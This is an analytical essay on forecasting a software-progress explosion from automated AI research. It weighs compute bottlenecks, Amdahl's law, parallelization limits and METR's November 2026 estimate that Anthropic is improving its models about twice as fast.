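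Davidson's own estimate relies mostly on his view that abundant labour could improve every part of the software, choose better experiments and run smaller ones. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold fairly implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement about the point in dispute, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

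He writes that within this range the ceiling makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That holds for the date of the invented company's thousandfold gain, which changes by only five months. It holds less well for the pace of research, because a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and about 32 times as fast at ρ = 0.

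### Why past growth in compute matters

The compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the AlexNet image-recognition model started the current wave of AI research. Research labour has grown by perhaps three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, adding more of one without enough of the other should have become nearly useless at some point.

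Compute was 100 million times scarcer in 2012 than it is today. If labour and compute matter equally today and σ is 0.71, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have made progress only about 1% faster, which is hard to believe. It also implies that companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but that share grew.

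In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine a company with fewer researchers and less time but the same total compute as today's companies. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a large number of automated researchers to make much more.

A low σ can explain why the gain from adding labour would be smaller than the loss from removing it. At 0.71, with equal weights, a company with a hundredth of today's labour would be about 26 times slower, while one with 100 times today's labour would be only about four times faster. But this explanation requires today's companies to be close to the point where extra labour stops being very useful. That would be a coincidence, though a possible one, because companies decide how many people to hire partly based on how much compute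 they have.

The usual reply to the historical argument is to count large experiments instead of calculations. Frontier training runs have grown along with total compute, so the number of experiments a company could run at, say, a hundredth of the size of a frontier run has changed much less than total compute. A low σ between labour and these experiments is then compatible with the past decade, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

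Forethought counters that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, so progress should have slowed if it depended on them. This rules out the simplest bottleneck model, in which large experiments alone set the pace, but research labour grew over the same period and could have made up for part of the fall. It is also unclear from this argument how long labour could keep doing so.

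### When better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

A fixed stock of chips doesn't have to mean a fixed number of experiments. If better algorithms let a company train a model of given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. In this constant-compute model, each doubling of the software level (A) doubles both inputs:

F(A · C, A · L) = A · F(C, L).

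The result is the same for every σ because doubling both inputs doubles output, even when neither can replace the other, as with left and right shoes. The compute bottleneck disappears, and an explosion again requires only that λ exceed β. If ideas do not get harder to find, the hypothetical company is back at 24 months.

The computing power needed for each experiment may fall more slowly than the computing power needed for each AI researcher. Most AI labour comes from running finished models, while most experiments involve training new ones, and some algorithms help with only one of these. Suppose each doubling of A lets the same computing power run only about 1.4 times as many experiments. With perfect complements (σ = 0), the number of experiments sets the pace, so research also becomes about 1.4 times as fast with each doubling, and the company takes 40 months. Even at σ = 0, the date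 depends mainly on how quickly the computing power needed for each experiment falls.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the opposite extreme, with experiment compute as the only research input in its equation for algorithmic progress. Better algorithms don't make that compute more productive, so a company with a fixed number of chips gains nothing from more AI researchers. If ideas get no harder to find, the ten doublings take 120 months. With β at 0.5, they take about 75 years. The assumption is therefore a poor fit for a forecast that depends on AI labour, even if it works well for forecasts in which compute drives most of the change.

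The constant-compute model assumes that experiments on AI models of today's ability remain useful. If researchers must always test ideas at the size of the next frontier model, the benefit cancels out, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. The company could avoid this by shrinking its main training run, but the resulting model would be less capable.

### Algorithms that show their worth only at scale

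Small experiments are enough only if improvements in small models predict improvements in large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as a crux in the debate over a software explosion. Researchers have found many improvements that fail this test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on how often promising results in small models disappear in large ones. Small tests can also miss ideas that work only in large models, and this error may do more harm. Training a model to reason at length would probably not have helped one as small as GPT-2, so a company that ran only small tests might have dropped the idea.

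The best-known example of an algorithm that improves with scale is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, an older design for processing text. At a training compute of 10^15 calculations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same performance. At 3 × 10^16 calculations, the advantage was 26-fold. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations, roughly the size of a large training run in their data, gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold.

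Most of that gain came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is typical, much of the apparently steady flow of new ideas may be the growing benefit of a few old ones as companies enlarged their training runs. A company with a fixed supply of chips would lose this source of progress even if its AI researchers were excellent and its small experiments were perfectly informative. A CES function of labour and experiment compute misses this effect because it has no term for training compute.

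The evidence for such a strong effect is still weak. The experiments used at most 10^18 calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure requires an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, and the relationship could easily change over that range. The study also didn't test improvements in training data or in the later stages of training. Epoch AI thinks better data account for much of recent progress, and notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. AI systems doing research could also look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale, although human researchers presumably had good reason to look for those already.

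For these reasons, Epoch AI considers a software explosion less likely than it did before, but still gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson gives 10% to 40% for nearly the same event. Epoch AI's estimate falls within that range, even though the two disagree about how strong the bottleneck is. By contrast, Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* rejects a software explosion as a plausible way to speed up AI's effects tenfold, mostly because of limits on experiment compute and real-world data.

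Five orders of magnitude in a year is a very demanding target. Epoch AI's best guess is that software already improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. At tenfold, progress would have to average five times its present pace. With σ at 0.71, even unlimited AI labour from the first day would barely be enough, since it could raise the pace to at most 5.7 times the present one. If software now improves only threefold a year, the required average is more than ten times the present pace, which would be impossible without more chips or experiments that need less compute.

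## Finding the work that AI does not speed up or cannot divide

Some of an AI company's work may continue at human speed after AI has taken over the rest. For example, more chips or cheaper experiments won't shorten a meeting that people still have to attend. Other work consists of steps that must be done in order, so adding researchers won't finish it sooner.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law dates from 1967 and originally described computers with several processors. If a share *h* of a job stays at its old speed and the rest goes S times as fast, then

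speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/S).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people spend 10 of those days reviewing and approving the work. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it can go at most ten times faster. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, which is only about five times faster.

The invented company has reached full automation, so its AI could in principle do all the research. But the company might still want people to approve large training runs, and technicians might still have to replace broken hardware. Suppose this work took a tenth of the time in month 0 and never gets faster, while the rest speeds up in proportion to the software level (A). Each doubling then takes 12 × (0.1 + 0.9/A) months, where A is the level at its start. Ten doublings take about 34 months instead of 24.

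| Share of work that stays at human speed | Highest possible pace | Time to ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 24 months |
| 1% | 100× | 25 months |
| 5% | 20× | 29 months |
| 10% | 10× | 34 months |
| 20% | 5× | 43 months |
| 50% | 2× | 72 months |

Any slow work rules out a singularity, because each doubling takes at least as long as the slow work in it. But each percentage point of slow work delays the target date by only about a month. If a forecaster can't tell whether the share of slow work is 1% or 5%, the highest possible pace is uncertain by a factor of five, but the date is uncertain by only four months.

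The share of work that AI does not speed up has to be measured in working time. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, November 2026) reported that Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code, but this doesn't mean that only 10% of the company's work still happens at human speed. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI now did all of it instantly, the other half would still limit the speed-up to a factor of two.

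The slow share can also change. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI, mentions a counterpoint from 1988. Under Gustafson's law, people with faster machines often take on larger problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code. The company now has Claude check every proposed change as well. In Anthropic's test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That takes some of the load off human reviewers, but people or better tools still have to catch the rest.

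If the invented company automated half of its remaining slow work after the fifth doubling, it would reach its target in about 31 months instead of 34. The gain is small because the first five doublings already took 27 months.

### Which tasks AI does, and how well

Economists apply the same idea to whole economies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe growth as the automation of one task after another. Tasks that are essential but hard to automate can hold back the whole economy, even while the output of automated tasks grows rapidly. This is related to Baumol's cost disease. As some goods become very cheap to produce, people spend a growing share of their money on things whose production has hardly improved.

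*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) applies this approach to research. In its model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly slow tasks hold back fast ones. The parameter θ measures this last factor. It works like ρ in the CES formula but applies to the outputs of separate tasks instead of to labour and compute. At θ = −1 the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, and Jones points out that Amdahl's law combines speeds in the same way.

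One of his examples sets θ at −1 and assumes that machines account for a third of research spending. If the machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research goes 2.25 times as fast. Removing the machines' third of the work makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the money saved pays for 1.5 times as many people to do the rest, which multiplies the speed by 1.5 again. In many fields the gain would be smaller, because AI doesn't improve microscopes or particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, research goes 1.44 times as fast.

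AI makes a much larger difference if it also takes over tasks that people do. If machines were infinitely productive, automating a quarter of the human tasks would make research at most 4 times as fast, and automating 90% would make it at most 225 times as fast. To make research 10 times as fast, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. It also has to be about 100 times as productive as machines are now if it takes over 60% of those tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%. Forecasters can therefore learn more from which tasks AI has started to do than from how much it has improved at tasks it already did.

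To reach the 225-fold figure, however, the laboratory has to spend its entire budget on the remaining tenth of the human tasks, which puts 15 times as many people on each of them. If it can't move people and money like this, the limit is 15-fold. An AI company would struggle to find 15 times as many people who are good at choosing research directions, and they might well get in each other's way.

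Jones bases his value for θ partly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. It covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a negative θ in all of them, with a median of about −1. But the study compared research teams with different members, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when machines improve.

He also points out that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is weaker evidence for strong bottlenecks than it seems. If calculation made up only 5% of the work and θ were 0, so that there was no ceiling, speeding it up a millionfold would only double the pace of research.

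Jones expects the largest gains in fields where thinking makes up nearly all the work, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research is similar, apart from its experiments. To measure the share of tasks that AI can do, he suggests breaking real projects into small pieces. For example, PaperBench, which tests whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. In 2025 the best system could do 21% of them, a figure that is now well out of date.

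Tests like this one cover work on a goal that someone else has chosen. Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Choosing a direction was therefore a good candidate for the slow share of the work in spring 2026, although the models were improving at it.

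### What eight times as much code implies

A company's output can reveal how much its slow tasks hold it back. The square-root formula in Kwa's July 2026 note, which turned eight times the code at Anthropic into a researcher speed-up of about 2.8, sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other research work at 1. (The σ of the previous section was between labour and compute.)

Kwa then lets σ vary. Suppose AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive and does nothing for other work. Let *w* be the share of time that researchers used to spend on code, M the rise in code output and U the researcher speed-up. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, then

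U = [w · g^(σ−1) + (1 − w)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Only M is known, so Kwa picks a value of σ, finds the *g* that would produce eight times the code, and calculates U from it. These are some of his results for *w* = 0.5.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
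| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The last column hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If σ is low, researchers soon have all the code they can use and spend most of their time on other things. To produce eight times as much code in the little time they still spend on it, they need a very large speed-up per hour from AI. If σ is high, extra code is very useful, so they spend most of their time coding and need a much smaller speed-up.

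At σ = 0, every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so no speed-up per hour can explain eight times the code. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only move the freed half of their time to other work, which would at most double both that work and the code. This is Amdahl's law with a slow share of one half. Kwa concludes that code and other research work can't be strict complements. He also doubts that coding has become 23 times as fast per hour or that researchers spend less than 17% of their time on it, so he puts σ at 0.5 or above.

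His formula again gives 34 months at σ = 0 for the invented company, where AI does not affect a tenth of the work. It gives about 28 months at σ = 0.5 and about 26 at σ = 1, because people freed from the automated work can put more effort into the slow tenth. Amdahl's law may therefore overstate the delay if a company can change its mix of work.

The eightfold figure is already out of date. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) gives a 45-fold increase in code output, which its headline calls productivity. Kwa's formula converts this into a researcher speed-up of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if σ is 1, and about 12 if σ is 2. The estimate was less sensitive to σ with the eightfold figure, because the two effects cancel only when M is close to 7.4.

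All of these estimates treat a line of code written by AI as equal to one written by a person. Kwa gives several reasons to doubt this, one of which is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an early-2025 METR experiment, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold.

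AI may also help more with unimportant code than with important code. Kwa models this and estimates a speed-up of 2.33 to 2.66 times, or 1.84 to 2.08 times after the correction for wordiness. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

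Some of the new code may do little for research. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to chart how all of a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. In a more useful example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The company would not otherwise have done the work, and it isn't obvious how much the fixes helped to produce a better model.

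The formula also assumes that researchers use their time as well as possible. Some may instead write more code because it has become fun or because the company makes it convenient, in which case the estimate is too high. It could also be too low, because if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times as fast, the estimate at σ = 1 rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds a twofold speed-up plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one number. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and the square-root formula would give a speed-up of only about 1.6. The case against strict complements would also be weaker, because 2.5 is barely above the cap of 2. Rush's figures and several of Kwa's are guesses. Anthropic could settle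 much of the disagreement by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even if AI could do every task, a company might not be able to use all its AI researchers at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that most growth models leave out this limit.

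He starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work writes a paper that already exists. More researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

Jones's growth model allows for some duplication through the parallel exponent (λ), but it assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor. With enough researchers, progress could therefore be arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

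Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers work on a problem together. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. The effective amount of research is the smaller of the research inputs a company has and the inputs its current methods let it use. Trammell thinks that inputs were usually the tighter limit in the past, but full automation could increase them so quickly that methods become the tighter limit.

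What happens next depends on how fast the cap on usable research rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, it never matters and the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than inputs but faster than the technological frontier, whose advance makes ideas harder to find, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a lasting acceleration.

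The invented company's research labour grows in proportion to its software level, A. Suppose the cap applies from month 0 and rises only as A^0.3. Each doubling of A then lets the company use 23% more research. With λ at 1 and ideas that get no harder to find, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before, and the company needs about 56 months. The table also shows the case where ideas get harder to find, with a difficulty exponent (β) of 0.3.

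| How fast the cap rises | Ten doublings, β = 0 | Ten doublings, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| As A, or faster | 24 months | 31 months |
| As A^0.5 | 40 months | 70 months |
| As A^0.3 | 56 months | 120 months |
| Not at all | 120 months | 363 months |

With these values, the right-hand column has returns to research (r) of about 3.3, which is higher than most estimates for software. A forecaster who knew r exactly but ignored the cap would predict 31 months, while the actual time could be anything up to 30 years. Trammell still thinks automating research would probably lead to an explosion. He objects that past growth rates, which forecasters use to estimate r, don't show how quickly the cap would rise.

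He gives two reasons why AI research has such a cap. One is the serial depth of experiments, or the number of steps that have to wait for an earlier result. Suppose an idea takes ten experiments to develop, each lasting three days and depending on the one before, for a total of 30 days. A thousand times as many researchers could develop a thousand ideas at once, but each idea would still take 30 days. Faster chips would help, and so would better ways to predict a result without running the experiment. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) studies inherently sequential problems and includes mathematical reasoning and physical simulation among its examples. Serial depth is also one reason to expect a minimum cycle time.

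A company can't avoid the problem by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that storing every possible version of a large model with 10 trillion parameters, even if each parameter could take only two values, would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. So researchers have to learn from some experiments which others are worth running.

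The other reason is coordination. AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on how to combine them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law from 1975, under which communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. The invented company starts with 10,000 AI researchers, who form about 50 million possible pairs. At the target it has about 10 million researchers and 50 trillion pairs. Most of these pairs would never need to communicate, but working out which ones do is itself work.

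AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and view of a project, so they don't need years of education or weeks of onboarding. They can also share code and experiment logs directly, and Trammell adds that they presumably won't leave to start a rival company. For these reasons, he expects switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together.

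The time this jump saves depends on its size. Suppose the invented company can use eight times as much research as in month 0 before the cap applies, and the cap then rises as A^0.3. The company would need about 25 months for its ten doublings instead of 56. Even if the cap never rose above eight times the initial level, ten doublings would take less than 32 months.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. Copies of an AI model now think much more alike than the members of a human team, which he calls a severe limitation. He expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Better AI could also speed up research without larger teams, for example if each copy became better at judging which ideas to pursue.

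Nobody has measured how fast the cap rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or slow each other down. Researchers could then give the agents better tools for working together and see whether that size increases. Fixing the time helps separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

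The experiment would be fairly cheap and would replace a guess with a measurement. But a small model trains quickly and its results are easy to check, so the groups could probably grow larger than in research that depends on long training runs. A forecaster would need to repeat the test with slower experiments before applying the result to a whole company.

### Losses inside a company

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction in the research process to prevent runaway acceleration. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he accepts that AI is becoming central to building better AI, but argues that adding agents and computing power also brings more repetition and waste. He expects these losses to come from the complexity of the models, the intuition needed to train them and the organisations that build them.

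AI agents do best when they have a single number to improve, but a model can score better on such a measure without becoming more useful to the people who work with it. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which Lambert considers a very different skill from improving one number. He gives post-training as an example, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. He writes that more than 90% of the difficulty there lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which researchers have to gain without making the model worse at other tasks.

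Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* partly answers Lambert by arguing that sudden insights such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Organisations may also get better at finding and removing their own bottlenecks. But Anthropic's own experience supports Lambert to some extent, since its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

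Losses stop the acceleration only if they keep growing. If friction wasted half of the gain each time, so that twice the research labour made research 1.5 times as fast, the hypothetical company would still speed up with every doubling. It would need about 35 months.

Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. The date this implies depends on the measure. Steady gains on an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to a constant doubling time, so the company would reach its thousandfold gain after 120 months. If the software level itself grew by the same amount each year, the company would need 1,023 years.

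## Comparing the models with what AI companies have measured

Until November 2026, outsiders had little data from inside an AI company to compare with these forecasting models. On 5 November, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. Several explanations fit that estimate, and they lead to very different forecasts for a company that has fully automated its research.

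### METR's investigation

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures from their assessment. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it also saw forecasts for a future model. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

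The main measurement METR could publish uses Anthropic's in-house capability index, the AECI. METR compared how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
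| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR could also find out when each model became available to most employees. This date matters more for the feedback loop than the public release date, because the model can help build its successor from then on.

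The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks wider ability. Anthropic's models also now solve most of the problems in many of its tests, leaving fewer that can distinguish a good model from a better one. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the same difficulty with public models, whose research abilities are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

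METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no significant bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next twelve months. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, and researchers told it only of "signs of life". Anthropic therefore reached the doubled pace with people still in charge of the central work, and was some way short of month 0 on the invented company's timetable.

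Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include what a forecaster would most like to have, the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of the bottleneck analysis. Publishing this material might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to combine it.

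METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research significantly but by less than a factor of two, according to Brinsa. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested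 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter for a forecast, but it matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra explains that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

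In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's internal data and gets Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. With only two data points, 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line and an S-shaped curve both fit exactly, but the line reaches 90% around the end of 2027 and the S-shaped curve reaches it in early 2027.

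### From a doubled pace back to the researchers

METR measured the pace of AI progress, but the models in the earlier sections take as an input the amount of research labour AI adds. Cotra gets her tenfold researcher speed-up by working backwards from the pace of progress to the labour added.

She starts with what determines a model's capabilities, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Faster researchers improve only the algorithms, so these have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast:

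2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2.

If they used to supply half, the factor is 3. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but she uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

To estimate the labour speed-up from the algorithmic one, she assumes that labour and experiment compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so she squares the range and gets 4 to 9. This step also assumes that experiment compute has kept growing at its old rate. The table shows how the result changes with the weight on labour, including Greenblatt's 0.55 and the one-third that Ho and Whitfill prefer.

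| Labour exponent | Algorithms 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8× | 16× | 27× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 6× | 9× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 5× | 7× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 3.7× | 4.8× |

Cotra then raises her estimate because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, and Anthropic can't hire fast enough to make up for it. She puts the labour speed-up at about tenfold after several months at the faster pace.

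The size of this last adjustment depends on the difficulty exponent (β). Suppose the faster pace has already made Anthropic's algorithms twice as good as they would otherwise have been. With β at 0.5 and no losses from duplicated work, the required speed-up doubles from its initial factor of 6.25 to 12.5. With β at 0.25, it rises to about 9.

By the same arithmetic, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. If algorithms used to improve threefold a year and now improve 2.5 times as fast, they gain an extra doubling about every five months. With β at 0.5, the labour speed-up also has to double every five months, and progress accelerates again only if AI's help grows faster than that. Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about fourfold in March 2026, and Cotra reports that they now informally put it at about twelvefold. It therefore tripled in roughly eight months,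 which is one doubling every five months. If both reports are wrong by the same factor, AI's help may be growing only just fast enough to hold the doubled pace. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of report.

All of Cotra's steps also start from the doubled pace of overall progress. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast as before, as in METR's figure for all developers, algorithms would have to improve 1.6 times as fast and researchers would have to be sped up by a factor of about 2.6, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. If progress were three times as fast, the top of METR's range, the factor for researchers would be 16.

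Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to the twelvefold reports from staff. The agreement would be more convincing if either number were more certain. A tenfold speed-up is also a strong claim. She compares it to a bubble where researchers live ten days for each day outside, so they think, read and talk ten times faster as well as code. If Claude led 26% of the work and did it instantly, but the rest went no faster, the overall speed-up would be only about 1.35 times. To reach ten, AI would also have to make the other 74% go more than seven times as fast. That is possible, since researchers use Claude heavily in work they lead themselves, but Anthropic's figure for Claude-led research is not direct evidence of it.

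### Why staff reports are weak evidence

People can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. According to METR's summary on the 3blue1brown website, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Yet Kwa recalls that the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%.

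The slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026. The developers used much weaker models, and Kwa attributes part of their misjudgement to inexperience with AI. METR had newer data on how AI speeds up developers by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but developers now gained so much from AI that their preference for using it made a randomised trial impractical. If the people who gain most refuse to work without AI, a trial can measure only the effect on everyone else.

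In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR said that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that it knew from its own research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A forecaster could correct for this bias using the 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated their speed by a factor of nearly 1.5. That would reduce the twelvefold estimate to about eightfold. In spring 2026, Greenblatt guessed that the true speed-up was about 1.55 when staff reported 4, and the same ratio would reduce twelvefold to about 4.6. The evidence for both corrections is weak, since the trial involved different people and tools, and Greenblatt had little confidence in his guess. But both results are still large, and both fall within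 the range of 4 to 9 that Cotra gets before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's method of inferring the speed-up from code output gives a similarly wide range. So AI probably speeds up Anthropic's researchers several-fold, but we can't tell from the staff reports whether the factor is five or ten.

### More chips for experiments

The needed speed-up would be much smaller if Anthropic had also given its researchers more experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates how much extra compute would have been worth using. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the price of compute stays the same, a company gets the most progress for its money by also using K times as much research compute.

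In Greenblatt's formula, the pace of software progress then rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers need to work only 2.5 times as fast, compared with 5.3 times if compute stays on its old path. Tadepalli credits AI with 55% of this gain and compute with 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80%, Tadepalli attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained, according to an AI-written summary of his post, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026).

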